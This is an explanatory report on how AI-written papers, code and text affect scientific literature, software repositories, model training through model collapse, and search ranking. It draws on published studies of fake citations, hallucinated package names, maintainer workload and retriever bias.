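The most obvious AI-written papers contain a chatbot's stock phrases, such as "as of my last knowledge update". In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched for such phrases, retrieved 227 papers and judged that 139 involved deceptive or undisclosed use of a model. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. Google Scholar listed them all alongside ordinary research. The 20 papers on health appeared at 46 web addresses, so a retraction by the original journal would leave many copies in place. The search could only find papers whose authors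 had carelessly left such a phrase in, and the count is too small and too old to indicate much about the scale today.

Formulaic papers built on open health data are harder to recognise. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and tests about 10,000 people in each two-year round, and its latest data cover more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data and look for a link between one variable and one disease. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

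The problems with these papers are mostly statistical. Researchers usually call a link significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If they test 700 variables against depression, about 35 will pass even if none is related to it. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each reported one significant link with depression and applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Only 13 links stayed significant. Some of the other 15 may be real, but the correction accounted for only 28 tests, and nobody knows how many more researchers ran and left unpublished. Researchers also chose which years of data to analyze. One paper on diabetes and an inflammation index used data from 2003–2018 and another used 2017–2020, though the survey had data for 1999–2020.

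NHANES is one of nine such datasets in Spick, Onoja and colleagues' *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026). Together these datasets yielded 23,005 publications in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from earlier trends. Titles have also become more alike. The GRADE Working Group (2026) reports that the word "trends" appeared in 69% of titles in 2025, up from 20% earlier, for papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of public health statistics. None of this proves that an LLM wrote a given paper, and some of the extra papers may be honest work that researchers finished faster.

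Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, also existed before ChatGPT. They are suspected of producing more than 400,000 papers over the past 20 years, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers after buying the publisher Hindawi. Even the NHANES surge started too early for LLMs to be its only cause, since the count had already jumped in 2022 and ChatGPT wasn't released until that November.

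Paper mills used to rely on templates, and the results were often badly written and incoherent, which helped reviewers spot them. In *Artificial intelligence*, the editor of the journal *Sleep and Breathing* describes a paper that lacked those signs and that the editor now believes an AI composed. The editor-reviewed version, submitted to another journal, used a large US health database, and the editor let it through because the English was faultless and the statistics seemed fine. Months later, the "same" paper arrived at *Sleep and Breathing* with the order of authors reversed and the hypothesis turned around. The editor only then realized that the first version should have been rejected too.

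### What reviews and research assistants lose

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question that meet set criteria and often pools their results. Doctors rely on these reviews to write treatment guidelines. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that some of the fake references from the *Lancet* audit already appear in systematic reviews. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Review articles of all kinds had a 57% higher rate of fake references than other papers, according to The Decoder.

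Still, citing an invented study wastes time and leaves a claim without support, but it can hardly change a pooled result, because there is no paper for a reviewer to take numbers from. Formulaic papers can change a pooled result because they are published in journals and report real data and significant results. Several of them may also use the same survey participants, so a review that treats them as separate studies will count the same evidence more than once.

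AI research assistants such as Elicit and Consensus search curated databases, which protects them from nonexistent papers but, Tay warns, not from real papers that are bad. An assistant that reads only abstracts would be especially vulnerable, because an abstract reports the link an author found but seldom how many links the author tried. It could accurately cite all 28 of the NHANES papers if asked what is associated with depression. It would learn that 15 of the links fail a standard correction only if it noticed that the papers share a dataset and then tested their results together, as Suchak and colleagues did.

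## What does AI-written code do to code repositories?

A programmer can run new code in seconds, whereas reviewers of a research paper seldom repeat the study. Running the code exposes many of a model's mistakes before they enter a repository, which stores a software project's code and its history. But faults that don't stop a program from working can stay in the repository for a long time.

### How much code AI writes

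Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that US programmers contributed to GitHub. The share was 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. To recognise AI code, the team trained a classifier on pairs of human and AI functions. They took human functions, mostly from 2018, had one LLM describe each in English, and had a second LLM write a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given one human and one AI function that it had not seen before, it would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

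Most newer figures come from counting traces of coding agents, LLM-based tools that edit files and run commands on their own. Some agents name themselves as co-author in each commit (a saved set of changes), while others only leave a settings file in the project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15–19% of GitHub projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) put the share at 22–29% of 128,018 projects by 21 February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, June 2026) found adoption more than twice as high in a sample of new projects.

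A project counts in these figures even if an agent contributed very little to it. Pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, measure activity more closely. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an online tracker, found agents' marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. But Amplifying's *Languages* page gives 19.4% for all pull requests in 32 programming languages, with Swift at 30.6% and Java at 9%. The figure therefore depends heavily on the sample.

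Code labelled as AI-written is rarer in software that other software relies on. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages. The share of their commits declared as AI-written rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. In 15 critical infrastructure projects, the analyst firm RedMonk could prove AI authorship for less than 1% of the code from the first half of 2026.

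These figures are minimums and may be far too low. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 28,154 of them. Cursor, another popular tool, left no marks on commits in an earlier snapshot. Because agents have spread quickly, AI's share of new Python code is probably now well above Daniotti's 30%.

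### What tests catch and what they miss

A change to a well-run project goes through several checks. Software confirms that the code follows the language's grammar, and tests run it on chosen inputs and check the results against the right answers. Static analysis scans the code for known bad patterns without running it. Then the project's maintainers read the change and decide whether to merge it.

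Tests only cover what someone thought to test, so they can miss mistakes in AI-written code. In Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but didn't define it. Python raises an error for an undefined name only when it runs the line that uses it, so the mistake stayed in the project for more than three weeks.

Other faults don't make a program fail. Code with a security hole works normally for honest users. A call to an outdated function works until the library's developers remove the function. Duplicated code also works, but someone may later fix a bug in one copy and overlook the others. Ordinary tests don't check whether comments or manuals match the code they describe. This gap is large, because documentation made up 39% of the 7,703 AI-credited files that Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected from GitHub for *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated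 Code*. Versions of ChatGPT that have since been replaced wrote most of the files.

### Is AI-written code worse than human code?

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 repositories. They ran static analysis on each file just before and just after the AI's change to attribute new problems to that change. They found 484,366 new problems in 9.1% of the commits. In a sample they checked by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real.

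| Type of problem | Number introduced | Share | Compared with problems the AI fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Slightly fewer |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | More |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | About 1.5 times as many |

Code smells are habits that make code harder to maintain. The most common was catching every kind of error, which can hide failures that someone should know about. Correctness problems, mostly undefined names, came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180. Of the problems the team could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The rate was nearly the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), so developers seem to remove most problems early or not at all.

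Liu's study has no human commits for comparison, so it doesn't show that humans would have done better. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They looked for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched the code beneath them with human code of similar length, in the same language and repository, from before the project's first known use of AI. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. High-risk warnings were about equally common in both. Of the AI lines, 14% were duplicates, compared with 28% of the human lines. But developers edited the AI code more often than the human code over the following 30 and 90 days, which suggests that some of its faults only showed up in use.

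Other research is less favourable to AI. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI-generated Python and Java more often had high-risk weaknesses, including passwords and other secrets written directly into the code. Mao's team found fewer such secrets in AI code than in human code. They suggest this is because developers clean up a model's output before adding it to a project, which can make merged code safer than raw output. Their sample may also make AI code look safer than it is, because programmers who label AI code are probably more careful than those who don't. In C, the AI code set off more warnings than the human code.

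On this evidence, AI code that passes review is roughly as sound as the human code around it, but both studies mostly cover models that have since been replaced.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually install some of the code they need as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code written by an AI model sometimes refers to packages that don't exist.

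Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models, all now out of date, produce 576,000 code samples. They collected package names from install commands in the output and by asking each model what its code required, then checked the names against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. The share was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

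Many of the invented package names recurred when the same prompt was run again. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Only 0.17% of the invented names were those of packages that had once existed and been deleted. Mixing up programming languages explained more of them, as 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript ones.

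Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in 2024 had invented 3.6%, so the leading models had hardly improved, though DeepSeek's open model had caught up with the commercial ones. Churilov took package names only from the answers and did not ask the models for more, so the 2024 and 2026 rates are only roughly comparable. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its packages.

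An invented package name does little harm while it is unregistered, because the installation fails and the programmer or agent finds out. But anyone can register the name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Once someone does, the installation succeeds, and whatever the new owner uploaded runs on the user's computer. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, just as a Google Scholar entry doesn't prove that a paper exists.

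A package name that models invented can also spread through documentation and other people's projects. Spracklen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a researcher registered one such name. People downloaded the package, and other projects came to depend on it.

So far, few invented package names seem to get registered. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 carried malicious software. Researchers may have reserved some of the others to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

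### The load on maintainers

Maintainers can keep bad code out only if they have time to review what people submit. Apache DataFusion, a free data-processing engine, had about 300 pull requests waiting in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to review every newcomer's work carefully, because writing a pull request took effort and showed commitment. Now a short prompt can produce one, and reviewing it takes far longer than making it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb writes that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. DataFusion has since limited how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once.

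Bad AI-written pull requests seem to be spread very unevenly across repositories. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar. They found 1,786 in just 76 repositories, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The monthly number rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026. The true number is surely higher, because many maintainers probably close bad pull requests without labelling them. In *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that the largest projects are affected most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

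Reports of security flaws have increased too. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes getting far more of them than ever before, often with an AI-generated fix attached, and suspects that many contributors mainly want an impressive GitHub profile. In 2026 the project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, and GitHub began letting maintainers restrict who can open pull requests. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that such limits reduce poor submissions but still leave maintainers to decide whom to trust. The malicious code in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted.

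Some maintainers have seen AI contributions improve. Miguel de Icaza estimates that about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that early AI fixes patched symptoms and were not worth merging, but that over the past year they have mostly come close to the right solution. This improvement helps small projects that lack volunteers.

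A pull request that a maintainer rejects never becomes part of the project's code, but it can still harm the archive indirectly. A reviewer with 500 requests waiting has less time for each one, including those that look fine.

### Do later models learn these faults?

Developers train coding models on public repositories, so the next model could learn to repeat a fault that gets past review. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, took four small models, had each write code, trained it on that code, and repeated this five times. All four got worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 37% of the problems in a standard test at the start and 4% at the end. When the researchers kept only code that passed a grammar check, it finished at 10%. The check did not always help. On another test, Code Llama fell from 39% to 21% without the check and to 9% with it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) also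 found that a model got worse after retraining on LLM-written code.

These experiments are much harsher than real training. Song's models learned only from their own output in each round, and a grammar check doesn't show whether a program gives the right answer. Developers can also run a model's programs on tests during training and reward the model when they pass. Song and colleagues cite one such method, RLEF, but did not test it.

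This kind of training should weaken any habit that makes programs fail. It probably does much less to reduce faults that tests miss, and might even reinforce some of them. A program that ignores every error will crash less often, so it may pass more tests than one that reports errors properly.

The package studies offer a rough check on whether models are getting worse. AI-written code spread rapidly between 2024 and 2026, but the best models invented package names at almost the same rate throughout, which is evidence against a strong feedback effect, at least for this fault. However, all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of these from the same web pages, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name, or overextended the same naming conventions. Human-written tutorials could have caused this overlap just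 as well as AI-written ones. To show a feedback loop, someone would have to find an invented name that spread through repositories after one model suggested it, and then appeared in the output of models trained on those repositories.

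## What happens to a model trained on an archive that contains AI text?

Song and colleagues' coding models got worse when they learned only from their own output. This is an example of model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy over generations of such training. Researchers can prove that collapse must happen under some conditions, and they have produced it in many experiments, but they disagree about how closely real training resembles those conditions. The outcome depends largely on whether older human text stays in the training data and how wrong the AI text is.

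### How rare knowledge disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse, which it attributes mainly to finite samples. Suppose a model has learned that one sentence in a million is about a certain village. If the next model is trained on 500,000 sentences generated by the first, there is about a 61% chance that none of them mentions the village. The next model then can't learn that the village exists, and neither can any later model, because each one learns only from the one before. Another equally rare village might appear three times by chance, and the next model would treat it as six times as common as it is. Each new model starts from such errors and adds its own.

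Two other kinds of error make this worse. A model may be too simple to represent its training data, or the training procedure may settle on a poor fit. Either error can lead the model to produce text that the original data would never have contained. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

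*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast a word disappears if each model only copies the word frequencies in its training text. The time grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared at the start. By the paper's formula, a word that appeared once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round and an 84% chance of being gone after ten. The chance of vanishing within ten rounds is 18% for a word that appeared ten times, and about three in a hundred million for one that appeared a hundred times. LLMs do more than copy frequencies, so these figures don't carry over directly. But Kalai and colleagues found that facts that appear only once are also the ones models are already worst at.

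To test collapse in a language model, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

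They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles had brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, they did 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. (Those models also went through their data ten times instead of five, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

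The text changed more than these scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some confused dates. The ninth model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model gave a high probability, plus some that it would never have written. To check whether repeated phrases were causing the problem, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, and the models did even worse.

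The team's use of beam search to generate text probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation instead of picking tokens at random, so it tends to leave out rare wording.

### The simplest case, worked through

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is fully described by its mean and variance. We can draw 100 values from one and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. We can then draw 100 values from the fitted distribution and repeat the process.

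The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. A sample's own mean always lies at least as close to its values, on this measure, as the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly too small. With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 99/100 each round. After 100 rounds it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of what it was. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is then about 60% of its original size. If the mean has stayed in place, a value more than two original standard deviations from it used to have a probability of 4.6% and now has one of about 0.1%. The spread has fallen by two-fifths, but unusual values have become nearly fifty times rarer.

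Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant from one model to the next. But Shumailov's and Suresh's teams both prove that the variance in any single chain of models goes to zero. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes extremely large in a few chains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain matters more in practice, because developers train one series of models and never see the average over many.

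The mean also drifts. In the maximum-likelihood version, it typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift, not the loss of unusual values, is why the average error in Shumailov's theorem grows without limit. The model therefore forgets unusual cases and, separately, becomes wrong about the typical one.

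Larger samples slow both. With a million values per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation for a list of possible outcomes that developers could train trillions of models on today's amounts of text before noticing the start of total collapse. This is reassuring about most of what models know, but much less so about rare facts. In Suresh's formula, a word's survival depends on how often it appears, so a fact mentioned once is at risk however large the rest of the archive is.

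### What changes if the old data stays

The results so far assume replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, except for the runs in which Shumailov's team kept 10% of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

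The first experiments trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen stories better. For a model with 9 million parameters, loss under replacement rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Under accumulation, it fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation. Larger models, up to about 125 million parameters, showed the same pattern. The slight improvement under accumulation may only reflect longer training, since those models had more text to learn from. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the stories that counted as real, so no human wrote any of the data.

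When the team made the models favour likely tokens more strongly, loss under replacement reached 5.82 by the fourth generation instead of 2.39, while loss under accumulation was only 1.75. This fits the suspicion that beam search exaggerated the decline in Shumailov's experiment.

The mathematics explains why accumulation helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of several inputs to predict an output. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points that each generation adds, and σ² the variance of the random noise in the outputs. After n generations, the expected test error is

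replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When new data replaces the old, each generation adds the full effect of its own noise to the noise it inherited, so the error grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, and its noise shifts the fit by a tenth as much. Because the error is squared, that batch adds only a hundredth as much error. The total error is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many generations follow.

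Training each model on a larger dataset than the last does not limit the error if all the data comes from the previous model. The fractions in the sum are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
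| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is original. The original data still limits the error, because the models that generate each later batch are also trained on it.

Real archives are closer to accumulation, because the existing web remains when a new model comes out. Training sets have also grown. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the leading labs already hold copies of the web from before AI text was common.

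The match isn't perfect. The proof assumes that each generation adds the same amount of text, but Visokay and colleagues found that AI text on the web has been spreading faster over time. AI text can also replace human text, as when an editor has a model rewrite a paragraph on Wikipedia, although the page history keeps the human version. And for anything that happened after 2022, there may be little older human text to keep later models from drifting.

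Archives also contain the output of many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats these models as a network in which they train on one another's output. In this theory, a model collapses if it trains, directly or through other models, on the output of a model that has no stable source of its own. A model that learns only from AI text can avoid collapse if that text comes from a model with a stable source. Variety among the models may also help, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

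### Why more data might stop helping

Gerstgrasser's limit of 1.64 compares each generation's error with the first generation's, so it leaves out the improvement that human-written data would have brought. If the archive had grown a hundredfold with only human-written text, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its starting value. When the archive grows that much by accumulating AI text, the error is 1.63 times its starting value.

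Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made this cost their subject. They also used linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. If n is now the total number of data points and p the synthetic share, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second contains c², which measures how far the rule behind the synthetic outputs departs from the true one. Adding more data cannot reduce the error below p²c² unless the synthetic share also falls.

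The size of this floor depends heavily on the synthetic share. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which the first term falls to at 100 data points per input. A 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 data points per input. So the "even 1%" claim is right that progress must eventually stop, but the error may be very low by then.

Dohmatob's proofs cover only linear regression and a simplified kind of neural network. They also assume that the synthetic share and the gap c² stay fixed as the dataset grows. The assumption of a fixed c² seems the most doubtful for an archive, because newer models make fewer mistakes than older ones, so c² should fall as their text replaces or outnumbers earlier output. It may hold better for obscure facts, where models keep guessing.

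Giving synthetic data less weight doesn't remove the problem. In one mathematical analysis, the best weight is close to zero when data is plentiful, which is nearly the same as discarding the synthetic data. Discarding it requires knowing which text is synthetic, and detectors identify such text imperfectly.

The experiments agree only partly with the theory. Small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when the training data included synthetic labels. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, synthetic stories slowed the gains from more data but did not stop them. Dohmatob and colleagues expect that the gains would eventually stop.

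### What developers find when they use synthetic text on purpose

A much larger experiment at Meta had more favourable results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten, either in a cleaner style or as questions and answers. The rest was textbook-style writing that the model had produced from keywords or outlines.

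Training on a mix of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. The best share of rewritten pages was around 30%, and training on them alone was no faster than training on web text. The textbook-style writing did notably worse by itself. A mix with one-third textbook-style writing overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did worse than web text alone.

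Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss that each mixture could reach with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size. The estimate for every mixture was lower than for web text alone, whereas Dohmatob's equation would predict it to be higher. One likely reason is that the web text was unfiltered. In the equation, the real data is perfect apart from random noise, but a real web crawl contains a lot of junk, and rewriting can improve it.

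The difference between the two kinds of synthetic text is probably the most useful finding for shared archives. A rewritten page takes its facts from an existing web page, usually written by a person, while a synthetic textbook takes them from the model's memory. If the same holds for archives, an article that a person wrote and a model polished should do later models little harm, and one that a model wrote from only a title should do more. But the study covers one round of training, and it measured how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true.

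Other developers use synthetic text too. According to a summary by Kang and colleagues, Meta gave its Llama 4 models a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data. Microsoft's Phi models use textbook-style text in their main training. Phi-4's developers say this helps with reasoning in particular, but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual grounding and make it more likely to make things up. Made-up examples can improve a model's reasoning without teaching it real facts, such as a person's birthday, so this trade-off is roughly what one would expect.

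These labs know which of their text is synthetic, write the prompts that produce it, and decide how much to use. They can do none of this with the AI text they collect from the web, so their good results with their own synthetic text don't show that AI text from the web is harmless.

### When selection prevents the decline

Filtering synthetic text before training on it can make it more accurate, even if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 800 are correct. A checker that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones keeps 760 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. The next model then trains on a set in which 95% of the answers are correct, up from 80% before filtering.

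This works only if the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, the share of correct answers stays at 80% however many it rejects. The grammar check in Song's coding experiment came close to accepting both at the same rate, which may be why it helped so unevenly. Running a program on good tests is a much stronger check. The only useful way to check a stranger's birthday is to consult a reliable source.

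In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues noted that a few teams had proposed filtering synthetic data to avoid collapse, but that rigorous study of how well this works was lacking. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites one paper whose title includes the claim that scaling up with synthesised data "requires verification", and another on proofs that models trained on curated output come to optimise human preferences. The second result implies that if people keep the answers they like in an archive, later models will learn to produce answers people like, and accuracy will improve only as far as people prefer accurate answers.

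Selection can also speed up the loss of rare knowledge. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work in which biased selection accelerated collapse. Suppose a checker accepts nearly all correct answers on familiar subjects but rejects half of those on obscure subjects because it can't confirm them. After three rounds, only an eighth of the obscure knowledge would remain, even though nearly everything in the dataset was true.

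### Rare knowledge and average accuracy

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

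A model's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on rare subjects falls, and this difference is important for people who use an archive. Suppose 95% of questions are about common subjects and 5% are about rare ones. A model that answers 90% of the common questions and 50% of the rare ones correctly has an average accuracy of 88%. If its successor answers 92% of the common questions and 20% of the rare ones correctly, the average rises to 88.4%, even though the successor answers fewer than half as many rare questions correctly.

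Something similar happened in one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, with a model that generated pictures of faces. Under accumulation, the model's error rose only slowly and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The loss may be harder to see in language models because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) describes, text can be fluent without being accurate. For example, a model can still produce a smooth paragraph about a village after losing the facts about it.

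Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare knowledge. The researchers don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the forecast is not an independent check on it. Kang's results support the prediction about average error, at least for one round of training. The prediction about rare knowledge is harder to judge, because most of the language experiments report average loss, which barely changes when a model loses knowledge that appears in few texts.

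A model that has lost a rare fact in training can still answer correctly by searching the archive, as long as a page with that fact survives and the retriever ranks it high enough for the model to read.

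## Do search systems favour AI-written text?

In laboratory tests, many retrievers show source bias, ranking an AI-written text above a human-written one with the same meaning. This bias seems to come mostly from their training examples, and retrievers trained differently often show no bias or favour human-written text. On the live web, Google's ordinary results seem to contain less AI text than the amount published would suggest, while the figures for chatbots vary widely.

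### How a retriever ranks pages

Keyword retrievers look for the words of the query in each document. The best-known formula, BM25, scores a document on each query word and adds up the scores. For one word, the score is

weight × (k + 1) × count / (k × length + count)

The weight is high for words that few documents contain. In an archive of a million documents, it is about 9.2 for a word that appears in 100 of them and 2.2 for a word that appears in 100,000. The count is how often the word appears in the document, and the length is the document's length relative to the average. With k set to 1.2, a common choice, ten appearances in a document of average length add about twice as much to the score as one, and no number of appearances can add more than 2.2 times as much. BM25 treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated words.

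Dense retrieval ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the query. A small language model called an encoder turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, often 768 long, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To score a document, the retriever multiplies its list by the query's, number by number, and adds up the products. A higher score means a better match. Developers usually train the encoder on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, most often from a collection called MS MARCO. Training raises the marked passage's score and lowers the scores of others.

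Many search systems then use a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and each document together and reorders the first hundred or so results.

### Testing rewrites against originals

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested retrievers on two versions of each text, the original and a rewrite by Meta's Llama 2. The texts came from SciFact, with 300 queries and 5,183 scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, with 7,830 questions and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 was not given the queries, so it could not tailor its rewrites to them. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant in every SciFact pair and in 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

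The retrievers did about equally well whether they searched only originals or only rewrites. The researchers then mixed the two and recorded how often the top result was a relevant original and how often it was a relevant rewrite.

| Retriever | SciFact, human | SciFact, AI | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE (dense) | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
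| BERM (dense) | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B (dense) | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever (dense) | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

All four dense retrievers ranked the AI version first more often than the human version, and did so again on SciFact when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. The bias was strongest in the re-ranker monoT5, which ranked a relevant AI version first for 39.7% of SciFact queries and a relevant human version first for 19.7%.

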